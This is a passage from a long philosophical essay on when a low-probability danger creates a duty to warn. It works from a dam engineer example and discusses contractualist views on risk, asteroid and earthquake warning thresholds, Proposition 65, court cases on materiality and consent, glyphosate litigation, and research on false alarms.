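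If the theory is right, the most important outcome may be one that probably won't happen. A house is unlikely to catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that a fire extinguisher can still be worth buying. Broome complains that climate scientists focused on the most likely amount of warming, even though more than half of the estimates available at the time gave at least a 5% chance that doubling the greenhouse gases in the air would eventually warm the world by more than six degrees. He sympathises with the scientists, because the middle of a range is easier to estimate from data than its edges, and because they were afraid of looking alarmist. An engineer who reports only that the damp patch is "most likely condensation" could make the same mistake, because her report would be accurate but would leave out the one possibility that the town needs to hear about.

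She shouldn't wait for proof either. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) distinguishes deciding whether a hypothesis belongs in the textbooks from deciding whether to act on it. Science needs strict standards of proof to keep errors out, but he argues that weaker evidence that a chemical is dangerous can be enough reason to change how people use it. All the thresholds above are far below the confidence a scientist would want before declaring that the dam was failing.

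Broome doesn't think that a small chance of disaster always outweighs everything else, though. He rejects the idea that a catastrophe could be bad without limit, since humans are a finite species on a finite planet. He also compares the tens of millions of deaths that climate change is likely to cause with a 1 in 100 chance of billions. The expected deaths are about the same, so the number of people the catastrophe would kill isn't enough to make it dominate the decision. He thinks it might still dominate because of the people who would never be born, a problem for the later discussion of extinction. The lesson for the engineer is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size before basing a decision on the worst case.

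### When is a worthwhile warning a duty?

An act can do more good than harm without being a duty. The formula counts all harms from warning equally, but the duty to prevent harm applies to people who can do so with little sacrifice, so it matters whether the harm from warning falls on them. Suppose the only such harm is that the engineer's employer will end her career if she contacts the regulator, and that this is as bad as 0.05 deaths. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, she would be giving up her career to save an expected 0.05 lives. Even Singer's stronger principle wouldn't require this, because her sacrifice is as large as the expected gain.

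So when warning others burdens the warner, she has a duty to warn only if the expected benefit to them exceeds her burden by some margin. If the benefit must be ten times as large, her threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. Ten is an arbitrary figure, and theories of rescue don't provide a better one. The margin should probably be smaller for an engineer than for a passing hiker, since dams are the engineer's job. No such margin is needed when a warning burdens the same people it protects, as in an evacuation.

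A threshold also seems to imply that an engineer may say nothing when the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,001 but must warn the town when it is 1 in 999. That seems absurd, but less so once we compare how much worse silence is than evacuation at different probabilities.

| Probability that the dam will fail | Expected deaths averted by evacuating | The same, less the cost of evacuating |
|---|---|---|
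| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 in 500 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | 2,495 |

Just above the threshold, staying silent is barely worse than ordering an evacuation, and a fairly modest reason, such as a promise to let a colleague check the gauges first, could justify it, whereas hardly anything could when the probability is 1 in 2. The reasons for warning therefore grow steadily stronger as the probability rises, but if she can only sound the siren or not, what she ought to do must change at some point. She also has milder options. As the probability rises, she might have to make a note in the file, then write a report, then ring the mayor at home, and finally sound the siren. Each step has its own threshold, and together they look much like a duty that grows by degrees.

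### One resident's claim to be told

The formula gives such low thresholds because it adds up the risks to 10,000 people, which Scanlon's contractualism doesn't allow. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker trapped in a television transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Adding up their disappointment might justify leaving him there, so Scanlon compares only the objections that single individuals can make. On such a view, the duty to warn depends on how strong a claim one resident has to be told about a danger that probably won't kill her.

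Contractualists disagree about how probability affects such a claim. On the ex ante view, people's claims depend on their prospects before anyone acts, so their claim to be saved from death is weaker the less likely they are to die. On the ex post view, claims depend on how things will turn out, so if someone is sure to be harmed, that person has a full-strength claim even though nobody yet knows who it is.

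Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which the ex ante and ex post views lead to different conclusions. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. A villager can find and remove the mine, but going out in the bad weather will give her pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1% chance of the injury and so a claim only a tenth as strong as hers, which means she may stay home. On the ex post view, the labourer who would be injured has a claim ten times as strong as hers, so she must go. The case would be much the same if she could not remove the mine but could go out and warn the labourers.

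The ex ante view does better in a case by the philosopher Johann Frick, described in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one leg of every child. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The second vaccine would leave about a thousand children dead, so the ex post view requires the first. Frick prefers the second because it is the better bet for every child, and a parent choosing for a single child would surely agree. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, and credited Frick's work.

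Evacuating the town resembles the vaccine case, since the residents both bear the burden and receive the benefit. A burden of 5 deaths shared among 10,000 people is 1/2,000 of a death each. The warning reduces each resident's chance of dying by half of *p*, so it is in everyone's interest when *p* is above 1 in 1,000. The ex ante view therefore gives the same threshold as the formula, without adding up people's claims.

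The result is very different when the engineer would lose her career by warning. Each resident's claim is worth half of *p*, and it outweighs her loss of 0.05 only if *p* is above 1 in 10. This threshold is higher than the formula's 1 in 100,000 by a factor equal to the town's population. At a probability of 1 in 20, she could keep quiet even though warning would save 250 lives in expectation, because no single resident has a strong enough claim against her. That conclusion is very hard to believe. If reporting would only give her an awkward afternoon, which we might count as equivalent to a 1 in a million chance of death, the ex ante threshold is 1 in 500,000. The view therefore still requires people to warn when they would sacrifice little by doing so, and mostly excuses those who would sacrifice a lot.

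Steuwer would soften this by letting claims add up if each is strong enough to be relevant to the opposing claim. At a risk of 1 in 20, each resident's claim is half as strong as the engineer's, so presumably it counts. At 1 in 1,000, each is only a hundredth as strong as hers, and she might still be allowed to say nothing even though 5 people would die on average.

Rüger also objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to whether we know who the victim is. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot Zeta, whose box is made of weak glass, or fire at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will save their lives but leave them disfigured by splinters. On a scale where a healthy life is 10 and death is 0, a disfigured life is 9.5. If we can see Zeta, contractualists agree that we must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of losing 10 points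 under the first option and a 25 in 26 chance of losing 0.5 under the second. The first is a slightly better bet for everyone, so on the ex ante view we should let whoever is in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make such a difference, and it isn't obvious why a warner should owe people less because she can't name the one who will die.

The ex post view avoids that result, but it suits catastrophic hazards particularly badly. In one of Steuwer's cases, a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. Either all of them will die or none will, so no one is certain to die, and even on the ex post view each person has only a tiny claim. The town below the dam is in the same position. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the dam will drown all 10,000 residents carries one expected death, as does a batch of medicine that is certain to kill exactly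 one of 10,000 customers. On the ex post view, the unlucky customer has a claim at full strength, but each resident has a claim only a ten-thousandth as strong. People would have less right to a warning because they would all die together, even though a death is no less bad for the person who dies when others die too.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, adds a threshold to the ex post view. A harm counts in full once it is foreseeable, meaning that the chance of at least one person suffering it is close to 1. He takes this condition to be met when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*, but if the risks are independent, Steuwer's figures put the chance of at least one victim at only about 63%. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing never reaches the threshold, however many people live below it, whereas a hazard that injures a few people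 among millions easily does. Endörfer's example is debris falling from aircraft. Someone under the flight paths is bound to be hit, so the ex post view seems to rule out air travel altogether.

Neither view, then, makes a single person's claim strong when a catastrophe is improbable. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* accepts this for the risk of human extinction and concludes that the world's poorest people have much stronger claims to help. For the dam, it seems better to conclude that the number of people at risk matters. If the engineer's silence would lead to 250 deaths on average, she has a duty to speak, even if no single resident could demand it on his own behalf.

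### Consent and fairness

Hansson objects that adding up expected harm leaves out who creates a risk, who agreed to it and who gains from it. A polluting factory may bring Sweden more benefit than harm, while its neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive little of the money. He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk through other people's actions. Exceptional cases aside, this right can be overridden only when that is in the exposed person's own interest. On his view, someone has to justify exposing that particular person to the risk, not just show that the risk is acceptable overall.

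The usual reply is that a right like this would forbid nearly everything. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*, argues that many of the principles contractualists offer in place of adding up harms are ways of adding up harms themselves. She says the rest work only in a few unusual cases, and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary activities that put others at some risk. Her argument is aimed at contractualism but also applies to Hansson. Driving might pass his test, because most people gain from a system of roads. Endörfer discusses a harder case, in which Jeb, an Amish farmer, lives under a flight path and never flies. Either Jeb can veto air travel, or the benefit to passengers overrides his right and we are weighing totals again.

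Fried's reply is convincing against a right to veto risks, but much less so against a right to be told about them. Planes couldn't fly if every farmer had to agree first, but they can still fly after someone tells the farmers about the debris. The philosopher Rahul Kumar would permit flights if airlines took due care and anyone who was hurt had a claim to compensation. But nobody can compensate residents who have drowned, so for a catastrophic hazard, a warning may be all that residents ever receive in return for bearing the risk.

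Consent therefore gives the dam's owner an extra reason to warn, which a passing hiker doesn't have. The hiker has only noticed the danger, but the owner is exposing 10,000 people to it, and they can't accept or refuse a risk he hasn't told them about. Suikkanen argues that people can object to the risks they had to live under as well as to the harms they suffered. On that view, the residents could complain about the owner's silence even if the dam held. The owner's threshold for disclosure should be lower than the formula implies, but it can't be zero, because households that received letters about every 1 in a billion risk would soon stop opening them.

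## What thresholds do existing warning systems and laws use?

The engineer worked out her thresholds from invented costs. Astronomers, seismologists, regulators and judges have set thresholds for real hazards, ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000, though some courts have refused to give a figure. The formula explains part of this range, since the threshold should be low when a warning costs little and the harm would be terrible. But "probability" means different things in different rules, and some of the rules exist for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm.

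### The asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a collaboration of asteroid observers, set up on the recommendation of the United Nations. It works with the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), where space agencies plan how they might deflect an asteroid. Their thresholds appear in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018).

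| Action | Probability of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send out a warning | above 1% | over 10 metres | any |
| Start planning on the ground | above 10% | over 20 metres | within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | above 1% | over 50 metres | within 50 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% figure as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late for anyone to act. It also thought individuals and governments could understand a figure like 1%. Most objects over 10 metres could have some effect at ground level, which explains the size limit.

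Planning on the ground requires an impact probability of 10%, while a space mission requires only 1%, even though it would cost far more. The difference is mostly due to timing. A mission works best with several decades' notice, because a spacecraft may have to inspect the asteroid first. Emergency planners can't do much until astronomers have narrowed down the strip of the Earth's surface where the asteroid might land, which SMPAG expects to be possible once the probability of impact reaches around 10%.

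A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes what followed. The first calculations gave the asteroid about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations usually bring such figures down quickly, but this one kept rising. In late January, the three centres that calculate impact probabilities put the probability at 0.5%, 0.89% and 0.99%, a difference of about a factor of two just below the 1% threshold. They checked each other's data while keeping their own methods, and on 27 January they agreed that the probability had passed 1%.

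Two days later IAWN sent out its first formal notice. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. An object at the upper end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. IAWN also told governments that the asteroid had an almost 99% chance of missing. It said the probability of impact might climb to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall back below 1%.

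It is normal for an asteroid's estimated impact probability to rise and then suddenly fall when the asteroid is going to miss. After a few weeks of observation, astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere in a long, thin region of space on the day of the encounter. If the Earth is in that region, it fills a tiny part of the space. More observations shrink the region, so the Earth fills a larger share of it and the probability rises as long as the Earth remains inside. Usually the region then shrinks until it no longer includes the Earth, and the probability drops.

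IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that on 4 February the network's leaders agreed to notify governments again if the probability of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. They also heard that an object of this size reaches a 1% chance of impact only about once in 50 years. A day later, with the probability at 1.6%, SMPAG decided only to keep monitoring. Its criteria called for mission planning above 1% if the asteroid was larger than 50 metres, and nobody yet knew whether it was.

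The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, well below the 10% threshold for planning on the ground. It fell below 1% on the 20th or 21st (NASA's review and the network's notice differ by a day). On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and reported no significant chance of an impact in the next century.

IAWN's notice wasn't a mistake. If its 1.3% estimates are accurate, about 99 out of 100 such notices should end without an impact. The notice was also a disclosure rather than a false alarm, because IAWN didn't ask anyone to evacuate. The three centres had been posting their calculations on public websites, so anyone could have followed the risk long before it reached 1%. At 1%, IAWN had to tell governments directly.

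### Japan's earthquake advisories

Seismologists cannot wait for better observations before deciding whether to warn, as astronomers tracking an asteroid often can, because nobody can yet observe a fault closely enough to say when it will slip. In March 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northern Japan, and two days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and its tsunami killed more than 22,000 people.

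Since December 2022, the Japan Meteorological Agency has issued an advisory for the northern Pacific coast whenever an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more affects the zone where a megaquake could start. According to *Japan Authorities Urge Vigilance After 'Subsequent Quake Advisory'* (The Japan News, 2025), the rule is based on statistics that put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more along the trenches there at about 0.1% in an ordinary week and about 1% in the week after a smaller one.

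The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first northern advisory in December 2025, and no megaquake followed. It issued a second on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. Its announcement of the second advisory, *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報について* (2026), put the chance of a larger earthquake at about 1 in 100, which it described as low. Officials asked residents of 182 municipalities to continue their daily lives but check their shelters, evacuation routes and emergency bags, according to the Associated Press's *Earthquake sets off brief tsunami alert and a megaquake advisory* (2026).

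The advisory week ended on 27 April without another earthquake large enough to trigger an advisory. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和８年４月20日16時53分頃の三陸沖の地震について* (2026) reminded people that a megaquake could still happen, and could come with no smaller earthquake before it. Officials expect an advisory about once every two years. On the agency's figures, the usual chance of 0.1% a week adds up to about 10% over two years, compared with 1% for the advisory week, so roughly ten megaquakes in eleven would strike when no advisory was in force. An advisory is therefore most useful for precautions that people can't keep up all year. The Cabinet Office chose one week to balance safety against ordinary social and economic life.

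A similar system covers the Nankai Trough off southern Japan, where the government thinks a megaquake could kill hundreds of thousands of people. When the agency first used it, in August 2024, the seismologist Naoshi Hirata put the chance of a larger earthquake within about a week at one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. Officials asked for much the same preparations as they later did in the north, although the probability was several times lower. The larger potential death toll could justify this, since a 1 in 300 chance of 300,000 deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, whereas a 1 in 100 chance of another 22,000 deaths is 220. But the preparations may be justified partly by luck, because an earthquake of about magnitude 7 triggers either notice, whatever the expected harm.

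Safety tips, a Japanese information service, also lists a higher Nankai Trough level, which applies after an earthquake of magnitude 8.0 or more. At that level the government goes further and asks some coastal residents to leave in advance if they couldn't escape a tsunami in time.

### Cancer warnings and drug labels

California requires warnings about much smaller probabilities. Proposition 65, the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act of 1986, requires a business to give a "clear and reasonable warning" before knowingly exposing anyone to a chemical "known to the state to cause cancer". The business doesn't have to warn if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, which state regulations generally define as at most one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for their whole lives.

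California's officials assume that the chemical causes cancer and calculate how many people it will affect. If they are right, someone in a population as large as the state's will almost certainly fall ill. The engineer's uncertainty is of a different kind, because the engineer doesn't know whether anything is wrong with the dam.

Under Proposition 65, officials consider doubt about whether a chemical causes cancer when they decide whether to list it, but not when they calculate its risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that an unlisted chemical causes cancer, and that if it does, 1 in 1,000 people exposed for life will get the disease. Each person's risk is then 1 in 10,000, ten times the threshold for a listed chemical, but Proposition 65 doesn't require a warning.

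US drug regulations address doubt about causation more directly. Under the Food and Drug Administration's labelling rules, a manufacturer must add a warning about a clinically significant hazard "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even without definite proof. A weaker standard applies to the label's list of adverse reactions, which covers events that there is "some basis to believe" the drug causes, and neither standard sets a numerical threshold.

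A numerical threshold would be hard to choose, because evidence about a new side effect often consists of a few doctors' reports, and nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Setting the standard too low can also do harm. If a speculative warning frightens a patient off a heart drug, he may die of heart disease. Such harm from false alarms is the *f* in the engineer's calculation, and it can be as bad as the harm that the label warns about.

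### What patients and investors would want to know

Doctors and companies often owe a warning to someone who has to make a decision. In these cases, courts usually consider how much the information would matter to that person.

In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that a surgeon had a duty to warn a patient of a complication with a risk of about 1 in 14,000. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood, and the surgeon, Christopher Rogers, offered to operate on it. She asked him many questions about complications, but he didn't mention sympathetic ophthalmia, in which damage to one eye causes inflammation in the other. She developed it and lost nearly all the sight in her good eye. The duty to warn depended on whether the risk was material. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely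 to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a very similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, so there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, because the chance of a grave injury to the baby was very small and the obstetrician thought that women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages", since it also depends on what the patient cares about and what alternatives she has.

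The formula explains some of this, since a warning takes the surgeon a minute and Whitaker had far more to lose than a patient with two good eyes. But if an obstetrician is right that a natural birth is the better choice, and telling patients about the risk would lead some of them to choose worse, the formula would count against telling them. The courts would normally still require it because the choice belongs to the patient, and the fact that knowing the risk would change some patients' choices is a good reason to tell them.

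American securities law is closer to the formula, although it protects people's money instead of their lives. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), shareholders sued because they had sold their shares too cheaply after the company Basic publicly and falsely denied three times that it was in merger talks. One issue was when merger talks become important enough to count as material. Basic wanted a clear line, at the point where the two sides agree on the deal's price and structure. The US Supreme Court rejected this and held that materiality depends on the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company. A merger can end a small company's existence, so talks may be material while the merger is still unlikely.

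In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the court applied the same approach to weak medical evidence. Doctors had told Matrixx that some patients lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. The company argued that it didn't need to tell investors because the reports weren't statistically significant. The court unanimously disagreed, partly because doctors and regulators also act on evidence that isn't statistically significant.

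Materiality alone doesn't create a duty to speak. The court noted in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless there is already a duty to disclose. The company faced liability because it had said something false. A moral duty to prevent harm also covers silence, because the engineer can let a town drown without lying to anyone.

### Glyphosate and disputed science

These tests are harder to apply when expert bodies disagree about whether a hazard is real. In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the weedkiller glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reviewed glyphosate repeatedly since 1974 and considers it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" (National Law Review, *SCOTUS*, 2026). *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas,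 2026) reports that regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree with the EPA.

The two bodies were partly answering different questions. IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer at some level of exposure, and it attaches no numerical meaning to "probably". Regulators have to consider the amounts people actually encounter. So IARC's "probably" doesn't mean that a gardener's weedkiller is more likely than not to give him cancer. The EPA's finding is also open to dispute. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set aside the human-health part of the agency's latest decision because it found the support inadequate, but the agency kept to its conclusion.

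California added glyphosate to its Proposition 65 list in 2017 because of IARC's classification, and farming groups and manufacturers sued to stop the warnings. The Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour by two to one in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The US Constitution protects companies from having to express the government's opinions, but governments have more freedom to require statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The majority didn't think a cancer warning for glyphosate qualified. California had proposed a wording that gave IARC's classification alongside the EPA's contrary view, but the majority thought even this would give people the impression that glyphosate was unsafe.

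The ruling sets a demanding standard for disclosures. When experts disagree, a short statement of what each side has concluded is probably the best anyone can write. But the judges were right that a balanced statement can mislead when printed under the word "warning", because readers assume there is a good reason for printing it. The ruling limits only what the state can force a company to say, so a company that thinks its customers should know about IARC's classification can still look for a lawful way to tell them.

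Meanwhile, thousands of people with cancer were suing Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, a weedkiller that has traditionally contained glyphosate. Edwin Hardeman won a verdict of about $25 million, which the Supreme Court declined to review in 2022, as Capital Press reported in *Supreme Court won't review lawsuit over pesticide cancer risk labeling*. The federal government at first supported Monsanto in that case but reversed its position after a change of administration. By 2026 it supported Monsanto again, according to KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026).

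John Durnell blamed about 20 years of using Roundup for his non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA had approved the label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto couldn't change it without the agency's permission. Justice Kavanaugh concluded for the majority that a state jury couldn't penalise the company for using the approved label.

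Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. She argued that the real federal requirement is the general ban on misbranded pesticides, which includes those with inadequate warnings, and that Missouri was only enforcing the same standard. Durnell had also argued that the EPA may be slow to respond to new evidence. According to Hjelmaas, the majority replied that manufacturers must report new findings to the agency and that citizens can petition it.

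The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) shows that the justices disagreed about how much freedom federal law leaves to the states. They didn't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer, or how strong the evidence must be before someone has a duty to warn of it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the same court let a patient sue over a drug label that the federal regulator had approved, partly because a drug company can strengthen its warnings without waiting for permission. A drug company and a pesticide company with equally worrying evidence could face different legal duties because Congress wrote their statutes differently.

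### Why the thresholds differ

The rules with numbers look like this side by side. Whitaker's case is a single decision, not a general threshold.

| Warning | Probability | What has that probability | What the warning involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, planning on the ground | 10% | one impact within 20 years | emergency planning |
| Asteroid, notice | 1% | one impact | a message to governments |
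| Northern Japan advisory | about 1% | a megaquake within a week | a week of extra readiness |
| Nankai Trough notice | 1 in several hundred | a larger earthquake within about a week | a week of extra readiness |
| Whitaker's operation | about 1 in 14,000 | near-blindness in one patient | a short conversation |
| Proposition 65 | 1 in 100,000 | cancer in one person over a lifetime | a sign or label |

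Warnings that take little effort, such as a sign or a conversation, are given at the lowest probabilities, as the formula predicts. The Japanese advisory is an intermediate case. If a week of readiness would prevent a tenth of the deaths in another disaster like that of 2011, then at a probability of 1% it averts about 22 expected deaths. That seems enough to justify packing a bag and checking the route to a shelter, but it would not justify closing every school and factory along the coast.

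The formula compares warning now with never warning, so it leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. IAWN could expect such evidence about 2024 YR4 within weeks. Even if the asteroid had faded from view before astronomers could rule out an impact, they would have seen it again in 2028, four years before the possible impact. Waiting is much more dangerous with an earthquake that may come tomorrow. A body that can expect better evidence in time may therefore reasonably set a higher threshold for costly preparations. This reasoning doesn't apply to the engineer if she has no further test to run and the dam may fail tonight.

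The asteroid rule fits the formula worst in how it treats size. It sets the threshold for a notice at a 1% chance of impact for every object over 10 metres, whether the object would break windows or end civilisation. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid large enough to kill all eight billion people, with a 0.5% chance of impact. The expected harm would be 40 million deaths, but the probability would be too low for a formal notice. Astronomers would surely tell governments anyway, and the public websites would show the risk. If astronomers did stay silent, hardly anyone would accept the threshold as an excuse.

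### How much the existing rules prove

Rule-makers had to consider the burdens these rules would impose, and they often heard from the people who would bear them. That makes the rules a better guide to where the duty begins than a philosopher's guess. None of these rules requires anyone to wait to warn until the harm is more likely than not. Astronomers, seismologists and judges reached that conclusion about very different hazards.

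The exact numbers are much weaker evidence. SMPAG chose 1% partly because it is easy to understand. Japan's officials wait for a magnitude 7 earthquake because their instruments can measure one within hours, and the 1% comes from what has happened after such earthquakes in the past. California chose 1 in 100,000 but could have chosen 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, which both appear in other American rules about cancer risk. None of these bodies seems to have found an objective point at which the duty to warn begins.

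A long-standing rule can also be wrong. Before *Montgomery*, British judges largely let doctors decide what to tell patients, so long as a responsible body of medical opinion would have said as little. The House of Lords endorsed that approach, which stood for thirty years, and many careful doctors followed it. The Supreme Court abandoned it because it no longer reflected how patients and doctors ought to treat each other. The old practice was some evidence of what doctors owed their patients, but the arguments against it were stronger.

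Borrowing a threshold for a different kind of hazard is particularly risky. Orbital data and records of past earthquakes support the 1% figures that IAWN and the Japanese agency use, but nobody can check such a figure for the engineer's dam or for a hazard that has never caused harm. This uncertainty might be a reason to warn sooner, if the true probability could be much higher, or to find out more before asking people to do anything drastic.

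Complying with a rule also does not always discharge the duty behind it. Suppose a pesticide company's own laboratory finds strong evidence that a product causes cancer, but the approved label carries no warning. After *Durnell*, a customer who fell ill would probably lose a lawsuit over the label. The company would have to send its findings to the EPA, and it could ask for permission to change the label. Until the agency acted, customers would keep spraying the product without knowing about the evidence, and the company would have the same moral reason to warn them as the engineer has to warn the town.

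## What do false alarms cost, and does stating the probability help?

If an engineer raises the alarm whenever a dam has a 1 in 500 chance of failing, about 499 of every 500 alarms will be false. That can still be the right policy. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that if losing a flock is a hundred times worse than answering a needless call, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one wolf. People now talk of "crying wolf" when someone gives an honest warning and nothing happens, although the boy in the fable was lying. They may even say it of a warning that worked, because if the owner lowers the reservoir in response to the engineer's report and prevents a failure, the town sees only that the dam held.

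The flock calculation assumes that the neighbours answer the hundredth call as readily as the first. The engineer's formula accounts for lost trust with *f*, the extra harm from a false alarm, which the example set at 5 deaths. One way to arrive at that figure is to guess that a needless evacuation makes the next alarm a tenth less effective. If the dam failed, that alarm would then save 4,500 people instead of 5,000. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the dam ever fails, the lost trust causes 5 expected deaths. The figure is low because lost trust causes deaths only if a real disaster follows.

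### Do people stop listening?

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to keep a town's roads free of ice for 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students also got advice from a computer program, and the experimenters varied how readily it recommended salting.

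| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Share of its alarms that were false | Freezing nights it missed | Students' trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The last column compares the students with others who had no advice, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference to what they did.

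The experiment found a cry-wolf effect. Students who got the most false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions than those whose program used the correct threshold of 20%. Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters could win back trust by raising their threshold a little, but raising it from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on the quality of students' decisions or how often they followed the advice. At 40%, students largely ignored the advice, perhaps because it missed more than half of the freezing nights.

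Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers as concluding that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings. That description seems fair for a change from 64% to 68%. But the study's conditions were far from those of a siren that is wrong 499 times out of 500, and the students had only a small cash prize at stake.

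About three in four tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms, so tornadoes provide evidence about the effects of false alarms when lives are in danger. The studies disagree. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found more deaths and injuries in regions with a high rate of false alarms. The article also describes a survey by Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, who were very bad at estimating how often their local warnings were false. Residents of places with many false alarms were among the most likely to take shelter. A 2015 review of research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods found that much of it showed no cry-wolf effect.

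Simmons and Sutter had the advantage of counting actual casualties, since people may tell a survey that they took shelter when they didn't. But regions differ in many ways besides their false alarm rates, and a statistical study can only adjust for the differences it measures. It is also unclear how the local false alarm rate would change what residents do if they don't know it. Both results may be right, but about different people. Sarah DeYoung, who studies disasters at the University of Delaware, told Nautilus that false alarms have made some communities more vigilant and others less so.

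The case closest to the engineer's happened in Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people below the Tolt Dam. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town. In July 2020 the siren went off, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed and that everyone should evacuate immediately. Residents thought they had an hour at most. Cars soon blocked the road out, and a horse trailer got stuck across another. Collienne Becker gave up on the traffic, went home and waited in her driveway to die, until a passing driver told her it was a false alarm. A crew working on the warning system had accidentally set off the siren, which sounded for more than 40 minutes.

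Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Becker now leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the weekly test, and says if the siren went off again, she would wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor drove up to the evacuation site after each alarm and found that nobody else was coming. But the director of the local senior centre said the experience had left her organisation better prepared.

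Tolt shows how high *f* can be, in lasting distress as well as lost trust. It is weaker evidence about false alarms that someone had good reason to give. Nobody in Carnation had any reason to think the dam was failing, and a siren that goes off because of a fault is no evidence about the dam's condition. Becker's plan to check first is sensible for that siren, though it could kill her if the dam really failed. An engineer who evacuates a town because of bad seepage readings at least gives residents a reason they can judge for themselves.

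### Telling people the odds

Half of the students who got advice in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment also saw the probability of freezing. With the program's threshold at 20%, these students followed the advice more and made better decisions than those who got the advice alone. Stating the probability therefore helped more than cutting the number of false alarms did, without causing the program to miss more freezing nights.

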